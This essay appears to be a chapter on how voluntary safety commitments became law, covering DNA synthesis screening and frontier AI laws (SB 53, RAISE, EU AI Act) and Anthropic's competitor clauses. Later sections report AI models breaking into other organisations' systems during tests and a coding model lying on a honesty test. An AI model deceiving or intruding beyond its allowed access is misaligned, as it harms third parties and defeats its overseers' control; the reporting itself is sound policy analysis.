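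The Department of Health and Human Services published draft guidance eight days after the consortium's launch and a final version in October 2010. It asked makers of double-stranded DNA to verify their customers, screen sequences and contact the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) about concerns they could not resolve. The guidance had no legal force, and even researchers with federal funding could spend it at companies that ignored the guidance. The consortium said the draft largely matched its own protocol, but some people in the industry complained that the government had set a lower standard than companies already met. In 2015 the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research organisation, found that most companies were complying.

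In October 2023 the department widened the guidance, which remained voluntary, to cover RNA, single-stranded DNA and *benchtop synthesisers*, machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA. The department also added harmful sequences from organisms that the law does not regulate, and asked customers to declare sensitive orders and show a legitimate use for them.

### Testing the companies

Companies had said for years that they screened, but an exercise published in 2024 tested what they would ship. With the FBI's approval, Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, and two colleagues placed orders with 38 companies for DNA fragments related to the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people. A careful company had reason to ask questions, because the buyer used a pseudonym, had no ties to influenza research, and claimed to work for an organisation that did no laboratory experiments.

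Thirty-six of the 38 companies shipped DNA. Esvelt told a Senate committee that the fragments were enough to make the virus three times over, and that neither his team nor the companies had broken any law (*Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*, 2024). Only one company recognised a hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Spanish flu killed 50 million people* (2024).

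The exercise gives no sign that consortium membership made a difference. Twelve of the 13 members tested sent fragments, as did 24 of the 25 non-members.

The consortium called the study misleading. It said the companies knew the orders were connected with prominent MIT laboratories and had screened both the sequences and the customer correctly. The first claim is hard to reconcile with Esvelt's description of the buyer. If the companies did believe they were supplying MIT, the study shows less about how they would treat a stranger. But if they followed the screening protocol correctly and still shipped the DNA, the protocol was too weak to stop these orders. Auditing the companies against it would not have helped, just as outside certification did little for Responsible Care.

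The exercise tested one type of order, and UNMC, the University of Nebraska's medical centre, dates the practices tested to October 2023, when the new guidance came out. Other evidence suggests that screening was uneven. In interviews at 18 companies, the researchers Kane and Parker heard that suppliers treated every order as potentially dangerous until they had checked it. But the companies differed in how sensitive their screening methods were and how they monitored their own performance, which Kane and Parker blamed on the lack of standardised oversight.

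In October 2025 researchers from Microsoft, IDT, Twist Bioscience and several other organisations reported that proteins designed with AI could get past some screening tools. They helped develop a software update, and in a second test the tools missed only 3 percent of the malicious orders. No law required the competing companies to disclose the weakness or help fix it.

Biosecurity experts disagree about how much protection even perfect screening would bring. Some argue that making a working virus takes practical skills that written instructions cannot convey, and that existing oversight of laboratories is enough. Esvelt told the senators that thousands of people already have the skills. Epstein and colleagues think that AI models could help less skilled people too, and recommend caution about sales. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) gives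 the goals of the funder Sentinel Bio, which the industry is still far from meeting. By 2030, the funder wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

### From guidance to obligation

The American government first tried to make screening compulsory through its research grants. Under the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which the White House science office (OSTP) issued in 2024, researchers with federal life-science funding would have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesis machines from companies that followed its rules. The companies would attest to their own compliance because no agency had yet worked out how to check it. The consortium updated its protocol that September to fit the framework more closely.

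The requirement was due to take effect on 26 April 2025. On 5 May President Donald Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework within about three months and asked for a plan to extend screening beyond federally funded research. The deadline passed with no replacement, and some scientists told Epstein and colleagues that they no longer knew which rules applied. For those 18 months, as before 2024, screening depended on what each company chose to do.

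The White House issued a new policy on 5 November 2026. Recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy from approved suppliers, who must verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The main change from 2024 is that the government will no longer rely on suppliers' own assurances that they comply. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and verify the screening systems, according to *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, CITI Program's guide for research institutions. NIST will also test suppliers. Benchtop machines will have to block jobs that a verified system has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding at once and remain ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

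The policy still leaves out anyone who does not take federal research money. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that a supplier with both federally funded and private customers may screen everyone, but one that sells only to private buyers has little reason to pay for screening. A future president could also revise the policy. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, welcomed the move to verification but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy does not cover the many benchtop machines already in use.

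Only Congress can close the gap for private buyers. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would require every company selling synthetic DNA or benchtop machines in the United States to screen. Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced it in January, and the House has its own bill. NTI wants Congress to merge the two and pass the result early in its next term, which begins in January 2027. Bills lapse when a term ends, so sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

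In October 2024, Britain published guidance similar to the American guidance of 2023. Britain asks suppliers to verify every customer and request updated details every 18 months. The European Commission's Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025 and still under consideration in June 2026, would go further by legally requiring sellers to screen, even when the customer has no public funding. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want access to the American market. The Montreal Protocol used trade in a similar way, but with the backing of dozens of governments.

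### Why companies ask for regulation

Esvelt told the Senate that the consortium had itself asked Congress for regulation. Twist Bioscience, IDT and Ginkgo Bioworks endorsed the Cotton-Klobuchar bill, according to Senator Cotton's office. In June 2026, leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an announcement by FAI, which co-organised the letter.

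The companies' most obvious reason is that they pay for screening and some of their competitors don't. According to the November policy, responsible companies have had to compete with others that skip safeguards. DuPont wanted a treaty on CFCs for much the same reason. A disaster involving one company's DNA would also hurt the whole industry, as Bhopal hurt chemical makers, so companies that screen have an interest in what their competitors ship.

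Regulation would also relieve companies of decisions they are poorly placed to make. Esvelt said companies do not want to sell harmful DNA to unauthorised people, but nobody tells them which researchers and projects are legitimate. A company that followed an official standard would have a better defence if a customer misused its product.

A less flattering explanation is that large companies want to burden small ones. A company with thousands of orders a day would pay less per order for experts and record-keeping than a start-up would. The bill would also require little new from its strongest supporters, since many leading American companies already implement its standards, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026). AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* includes the commercial benefit in its case for screening, arguing that compliant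 companies would gain an advantage while those unwilling to comply would lose access to the American market.

Under both explanations, leading companies would endorse a law they already mostly obey, so the endorsements alone don't show which is right. The industry's history is more helpful. In 2009, two of the largest manufacturers wanted the cheaper, weaker standard, but a plan to burden small rivals would require the opposite. The consortium's founders also invited any company with significant business in gene synthesis to join. And if the law brings independent testing, large companies will have something to lose, since nearly all the consortium members in Esvelt's exercise shipped the fragments.

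A wish for equal costs therefore seems the better explanation, though a law passed for that reason could still harm small companies. Hopkins lists *regulatory capture*, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, among the risks. The effect on small companies would depend largely on details such as the price of certification and who maintains the list of dangerous sequences. NIST will maintain the list under the November policy, so small suppliers won't have to compile their own, and free screening software also helps them.

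An industry group can also call for federal law as a way to oppose a stricter state law. In 2021 Maryland considered a bill to certify DNA suppliers and fine uncertified ones up to $1,000 a day. The state's technology industry council opposed the bill, arguing that the subject needed federal regulation rather than a patchwork of state laws. The sponsors withdrew it, and more than five years later, still no federal law covers every supplier.

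Consortium members began screening without such a law and have continued since 2009 although some rivals never started, so their restraint does not strictly depend on a law or on every rival screening too. But competition affects how thoroughly a company screens as well as whether it does. Running software on every order costs little, while paying an expert to question a doubtful customer costs more and may lose the sale. A company therefore gains most by skimping on this questioning, and until NIST begins its tests, customers and competitors have no reliable way to tell whether it has.

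## AI safety pledges and the laws that followed, 2023 to 2026

Like the DNA companies, AI developers promised safeguards before any law required them. In early 2023 hardly any law dealt specifically with AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The companies that train these models, called *frontier developers*, then made two sets of public promises to governments. By 2026 California and the European Union had made parts of those promises compulsory, and New York was about to do the same.

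### Promises to the White House and at Seoul

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Stability AI, joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and one another. They promised to guard the weights of unreleased models, which are the numbers a model learns in training, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model. They also promised to reward outsiders who found flaws, help people recognise AI-generated content, report publicly on their models' abilities and limits, study harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

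The commitments were meant to last until regulation covered the same issues. There was no penalty for breaking them, and nobody was assigned to check compliance. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any then available, including GPT-4, so a company could release a weaker model without following the commitments. The September version applied to models more powerful than the company's own best model.

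In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies made a more specific promise. They included all seven of the first White House signatories, Elon Musk's company xAI, Mistral of France, Samsung of South Korea and Zhipu of China, now called Z.ai. Each agreed to publish a *safety framework*, a policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards, before the next summit in Paris in February 2025. Each company would set its own limits on severe risk and would not develop or deploy a model whose risk it could not keep within them. There was no penalty for breaking these commitments either.

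### Scoring the promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments had kept them. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models or ran a programme to detect insider threats. They searched for documents each company had published by the end of 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 if they did not or if the search found nothing.

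The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off date, came last with 13 percent. Six of the seven companies that had signed in July 2023 received the six highest scores, all at least 60 percent. Early signatories may have taken the promises more seriously, but these six are also large companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

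The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent. This commitment had three indicators, so the 16 companies could have earned 48 points in total. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI together earned about eight, and the other 11 companies earned none.

These scores measure what companies disclosed rather than what they did. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. A company with excellent security may keep quiet about it to avoid helping thieves, and some signatories hardly train any models of their own. The 17 percent is therefore poor evidence that weights were easy to steal. A company can also score well by describing good practices that it follows badly. The scores do show that, 17 months after the first promises, outsiders could find evidence for only about half of what the companies had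 said they would do. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a progress report six months after making such a commitment.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, relies more on expert judgement. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI failed. The reviewers found that companies were publishing fuller frameworks, but these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds or truly independent audits. They also criticised leading companies for weakening earlier pledges to pause.

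The institute campaigns on AI risk, and its index partly reflects its own views. The 37 indicators include whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised, and whether it answered the institute's survey. The grades usefully summarise what critics think of each company, but they are not a neutral measure of danger.

### Late and disputed promises

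Individual promises are easier to judge than overall scores. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several disputes documented by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. In February 2025, when the Seoul deadline fell, xAI published a draft safety policy that was mostly placeholders. A fuller version, published six months late in August, barred xAI from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time on that test. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

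The dispute with OpenAI was about the wording of its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated highly capable in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, that rating should have triggered safeguards against *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In its own safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. The company said the wording was ambiguous and that it had intended these safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. It also said it had no robust way to measure that ability. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, thought the wording was clear.

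Google had promised new safety evaluations whenever an update materially improved performance. That same month it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6 percent on a test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. Google said the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 model, and later added that it had carried out further evaluations. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think was already running on this new model, which would mean that people used it for seven days before Google published an evaluation of it.

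The Midas Project looks for violations, so its cases do not show how often companies keep their promises. But the companies did not dispute most of the basic facts. The disagreement was over what their own rules meant, and no outside body had the authority to settle it before a release.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Z.ai had still not published a framework by mid-2026, more than a year after the Seoul deadline. The institute says the company defers to government guidance on the most serious risks.

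Anthropic deserves credit for reporting some of its own lapses. In an October 2024 review, included in the version history of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company disclosed that one round of evaluations had finished three days late and that some evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities (Anthropic, 2026). It judged the added risk minimal. In response, it started tracking the missing techniques, but it also loosened its rule on timing by extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six.

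### The new legal floor

California was the first American state to require safety frameworks. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before he signed SB 53 in September 2025. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

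These large developers must publish a framework for managing *catastrophic risk* and follow it. The law defines this as a risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside assessments, the security of weights and the company's internal use of its models. Developers must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The law also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers.

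SB 53 does not specify how much risk is too much or which safeguards a model needs. A Californian AI developer writes its own limit, unlike a pulp mill, whose permit set a numerical limit on its discharges. The developer can also change its limit, as long as it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's law is similar to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, but requires developers to describe their frameworks "in detail" and report serious incidents sooner. Large developers must also register with a new state office, disclose their main owners and pay for the office's work.

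The European Union's AI Act covers companies that offer *general-purpose* AI models in the EU, wherever those companies are based. Developers of models that pose *systemic risk* must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

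A code of practice explains how to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary and does not conclusively prove compliance (text in Zacherl's online edition). Signatories promise to base decisions about developing, releasing or using a model on whether its systemic risks are acceptable (quoted in Future of Life Institute, 2025). This promise goes further than California's law, although each company still makes the first judgement about what is acceptable.

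| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Publish and follow a framework; report on new models | Much the same, plus registration and fees | Assess and reduce risks; protect models |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Without undue delay |
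| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

The maximum penalties differ widely. Gallagher puts Anthropic's annual revenue at nearly $20 billion in early 2026. At that rate, the company would earn enough to cover California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation in less than half an hour. The EU's maximum of 3 percent of annual worldwide revenue would be about $600 million.

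### The first enforcement

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's had entered the systems of three organisations. These incidents were an early test of the new laws.

California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover the OpenAI hack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This is because the law's definition of a reportable incident usually excludes a break-in that injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage, unless the model deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which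 the company had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pursued OpenAI anyway. He opened an investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). In November he sued, accusing the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the department's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported that he also called OpenAI a public nuisance. Nuisance law does not depend on SB 53's definition of an incident and is much older than the statute. If the suit succeeds, AI developers will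 have the same reason as 3M to worry about conduct that no specific rule forbids.

In September, the Midas Project separately complained that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing the risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Before 2026 this would have been only a broken promise, but SB 53 now legally requires companies to follow their own frameworks.

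The European Commission gained its enforcement powers days after the hacks came to light. It can demand documents, examine models, order changes and impose fines (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). By late August it had sent questions to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents about the incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Commission's AI Office considered these documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

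In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The Commission may not have the power to act on these incidents. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Both companies' models escaped during tests, so some lawyers argue that the law does not apply. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. MLex (2026) reported in September that some lawmakers and lawyers wanted to know whether the Act needed updating to cover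 models still in testing.

Whether the Act covers the models may depend on how they were used before the tests. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, argues that the Act applies once a developer uses a system internally, even if the developer never sells it. On that view, a model already in use inside OpenAI would be covered, but one that had only been tested might not be. The exemption also excludes testing in real-world conditions. The companies intended to isolate these tests, but the models attacked real organisations, and it is uncertain how a court would classify the tests.

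Under a narrow reading, the law would not apply during some of the riskiest work, because developers usually test a model's most dangerous abilities before they release it. A broad reading could discourage companies from running these tests, and that risk is presumably part of the reason for the exemption.

### One document for the law, another for the company

OpenAI and Anthropic each now have two policies on severe risk, one to comply with the law and one voluntary. Anthropic published its legal document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, on 19 December 2025. The company was the first major developer to explain how it would comply with California's SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). In its announcement, Anthropic said that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary policy and reflect what it considered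 best practice, even where that went beyond or differed from the law.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes itself as meeting "baseline legal requirements" and covers both California's law and the EU code. The Preparedness Framework remains OpenAI's own approach, including where its practices exceed the law. It may define catastrophic risk differently, and it does not depend on how much computing power went into a model.

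Both legal documents cover cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and both sort models into tiers by capability. OpenAI's also covers harmful manipulation, although the company calls its work on that risk exploratory. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough safeguards. But it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold partly by "holistic judgment", which would make a breach hard to prove.

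Gallagher writes that Anthropic's legally required document is much thinner than its voluntary one, and that it defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic says the required document explains its approach to safeguards and builds on practices it has followed for years. Both descriptions can be true, since a company can describe a practice without committing to continue it.

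Because Anthropic's voluntary policy is separate from the framework it must follow under SB 53, the company could change the policy without altering the framework. It issued four versions of the policy between February and May 2026. The first dropped the company's commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. A later one let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

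Anthropic had argued that SB 53 would prevent companies from quietly abandoning their commitments when competition grew. But the law would have allowed Anthropic to drop the pause commitment even from its legal framework, provided it published its reasons. Anthropic did publish its reasons for the February rewrite.

SB 53 may let California hold developers to their voluntary policies in two ways, though no court has settled either. The law forbids misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whatever document they appear in, so the state could plausibly sue a company that published a voluntary safeguard it knew it was not following. The state could also argue that a voluntary policy fits the law's broad definition of a framework, which would require the company to comply with it.

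### Whether the law rewards modest promises

A law that binds a company to its own policy can discourage it from promising much. Suppose a developer is considering a promise to have outsiders test every new model for loss of control. If it makes the promise in a voluntary policy and misses a test, it faces embarrassment. Missing a test after making the same promise in the framework the law requires also exposes it to a fine and a lawsuit by the attorney general. Its lawyers will recommend leaving the promise out and describing in general terms how it uses outside testers, since that probably still complies with the law.

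Some of the evidence fits this prediction. OpenAI and Anthropic already had detailed safety frameworks, but both wrote separate documents for the law instead of submitting those frameworks. Gallagher thinks Anthropic designed its legal document to be easy to satisfy, and warns that other companies will follow. The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI's missing risk assessments would have been weaker if OpenAI had never promised to publish them, so companies may also become more careful about what they promise.

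But the fine is tiny for companies of this size, so it can explain only a little caution. Fear of bad publicity or a larger lawsuit probably matters more. Companies also have an innocent reason to keep two documents, because the law uses fixed definitions and computing thresholds, while a company may want to revise its own policy as its researchers learn more. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic changed a threshold for chemical and biological weapons because it thought the new version described the danger better.

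The law has also made some companies promise more. California's legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks, but not all of them reported enough. The Future of Life Institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Other pressures may have contributed, and longer frameworks are not always stricter. But the law now requires a company that might have published nothing to address ten subjects and follow what it writes.

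The law doesn't seem to have caused the best-known retreat either. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment from its voluntary policy, which is separate from the document the law requires, and its chief scientist blamed competition. Separating the two documents should already have dealt with any fear of prosecution, so that fear was probably not the main reason. The law has probably encouraged companies to write cautious legal documents, but there is little evidence so far that it has weakened their voluntary ones.

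Outside audits alone would not make a modest framework stronger, just as certification did not give Responsible Care's members stricter targets. Minimum standards would make it stronger, but they are hard to write. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argues that the technology changes too fast for legislators to define best practices and that SB 53's flexibility may be a strength. Gallagher agrees that politicians should not write the technical rules, and proposes an expert body under government supervision, like the one that sets American accounting standards.

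Legislators have already considered stricter requirements and left them out of the final laws. An early draft of SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The original New York bill would have required policies specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed them, according to the New York State Senate's text of the bill.

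In May 2026 Andrew Gounardes, a New York state senator, tried again with a bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), that would require the state's new AI office to set minimum standards for companies' frameworks by July 2028. But the White House has recommended that Congress override state AI laws without requiring safety frameworks at the federal level. If Congress did so, publishing a framework could become voluntary again for American developers, except those that sell their models in Europe.

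## AI company policies that depend on what rivals do

California and New York require large AI developers to publish a safety framework but let them decide how strong their safeguards are. A developer can therefore include a *competitor clause*, which makes its safeguards depend on what its competitors do. By April 2025 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each published one, and in February 2026 Anthropic reorganised its whole policy around the idea that one company cannot make AI safe by itself.

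### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, matched levels of capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic described levels 2 and 3 in detail and left level 4 and above largely undefined.

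Anthropic's 2023 policy made one narrow exception to its restrictions. The company could imagine loosening them, in consultation with governments, in an extreme emergency such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. A commercial rival with poor safeguards would not have been enough to justify this. As written, the policy was close to unilateral restraint, but Anthropic was also counting on others to follow. It expected some later safeguards to be too hard for one company, and hoped governments would be helping by the time those safeguards were needed.

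A footnote in the October 2024 version made the exception much wider, so that an ordinary competitor's actions could trigger it and Anthropic no longer had to consult a government first. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed one of the policy's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and so posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that doing so would add little to a danger that already existed. If it did lower them, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the American government to regulate.

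Anthropic's policy changed what the company built. To meet its level 3 standard, Anthropic developed filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it switched on the full set of level 3 safeguards in May 2025. It says it did this alone and at reasonable cost, but it had not yet reached the more expensive levels.

### Version 3.0

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its next threshold, for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the policy.

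Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the commitment to pause whenever safeguards fell short. Anthropic explained that the old policy had aimed to keep the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what other developers did, but that society faces the combined risk from all developers. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the others "would set the pace" and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" and said it was changing the policy in advance.

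In its announcement, Anthropic gave more specific reasons. Its tests could no longer clearly show that a model's biological risk was low, but they did not show that it was high either, so they were poor evidence for persuading other companies or governments to act. American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards it had sketched for later levels might also be impossible for any company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited RAND, an American research organisation, which had judged in a report that protecting model weights from the most capable national intelligence services was "currently not possible".

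The new policy has two lists. One contains what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals. The other contains what it thinks the whole industry would need to do to keep catastrophic risk low, and Anthropic writes of these measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The lists differ most for models that can automate AI research. For these models, Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should be able to make a strong case that even attackers backed by a leading state could not steal the model or misuse it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, keep central logs of all critical development work, test its models for dangerous tendencies and publish the results. These steps are useful, but a company could complete all of them and still be unable to make that case.

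Anthropic also lists many of its plans in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. The company promises to grade its own progress and to try not to weaken goals just because it has missed them.

### Appendix A in a three-way race

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest known version, took effect on 8 July and retains some duties to delay in an appendix on competitors. Two of the appendix's three rules concern *highly capable* models, which cross the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years' progress in one year. If computing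 power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, so doubling the speed would require an 81-fold gain in one year.

Suppose that three developers are racing. A follows Anthropic's rules, while B and C are its only serious rivals. (The developers and all their numbers are invented.)

The first rule applies when a company has a clear lead. Suppose A will have a highly capable model next month and has clear evidence that B and C are at least a year behind. A must delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If that requires five months of security work, A waits five months. But if A learns in the third month that B is only weeks away, it no longer believes that it has a significant lead, and its duty to delay ends with two months of work still to do.

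The second rule applies when B and C are level with A, and A has strong evidence that both can argue convincingly that they have contained the risk. A must then match or exceed their overall level of protection. If B and C have each cut the yearly chance of a thief stealing their weights to 2 percent and A's is still 6 percent, A has to delay until it catches up. This conditional restraint would suit an assurance game. But the rule applies only if *all* the competitors with highly capable models have strong safeguards, so if C's are weak, A has no duty under this rule to match B.

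The third rule applies at any level of capability. Suppose B introduces a filter that stops 95 percent of attempts to get help with a weapon, while A's filter stops 80 percent. If A could build a comparable filter for what B spent or less, it must make a significant effort to do so, but it does not have to delay anything in the meantime. If the filter would cost A three times as much, the rule does not apply.

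The remaining case is when rivals are close and at least one of them has weak safeguards. The first rule doesn't apply because A has no clear lead, and the second doesn't apply because of the rival with weak safeguards. The third might require A to copy a good idea, but not to wait. So nothing in the appendix requires A to delay a dangerous model here, where a race is most likely to end badly.

Anthropic would still have some obligations in this case. If it judged that the industry as a whole was imposing a high risk and justified going ahead partly by pointing to rivals, it would have to publish an analysis of the competition, the benefits of continuing, and its efforts to get governments to act. If that reasoning played a major role in the decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust would have to explicitly approve the report. These rules are procedural and leave Anthropic free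 to decide either way. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover. In late November 2026 it postponed training its next flagship model until January, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* (2026).

The gap follows from the policy's logic, since in both of the games described at the start a developer facing a racing rival does better to race, and Anthropic has kept the freedom to do that. But the information problem makes the gap larger. The first rule applies only when there is clear evidence that rivals are far behind, and the second only when there is strong evidence that they are safe. A developer that knows little about its rivals has neither, so it is as free to race as one facing a careless rival. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which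 scenario applies and will have to use its judgement.

### Whether the rules now apply

The first two rules may already matter. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic estimated that its progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw the unredacted version and calculated that the report's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called it plausible that the company had crossed its threshold by 15 July, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that it had not. The writer Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, disagreed in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), reading METR's wider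 findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

A week before that July date, Anthropic had changed the threshold. Under version 3.4, the threshold is not crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that steady progress is not a sign of it. The distinction is reasonable, but the change also shows how much control a company has over a rule when it writes both the rule and the definition of what triggers it.

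On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on any model it had observed. The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

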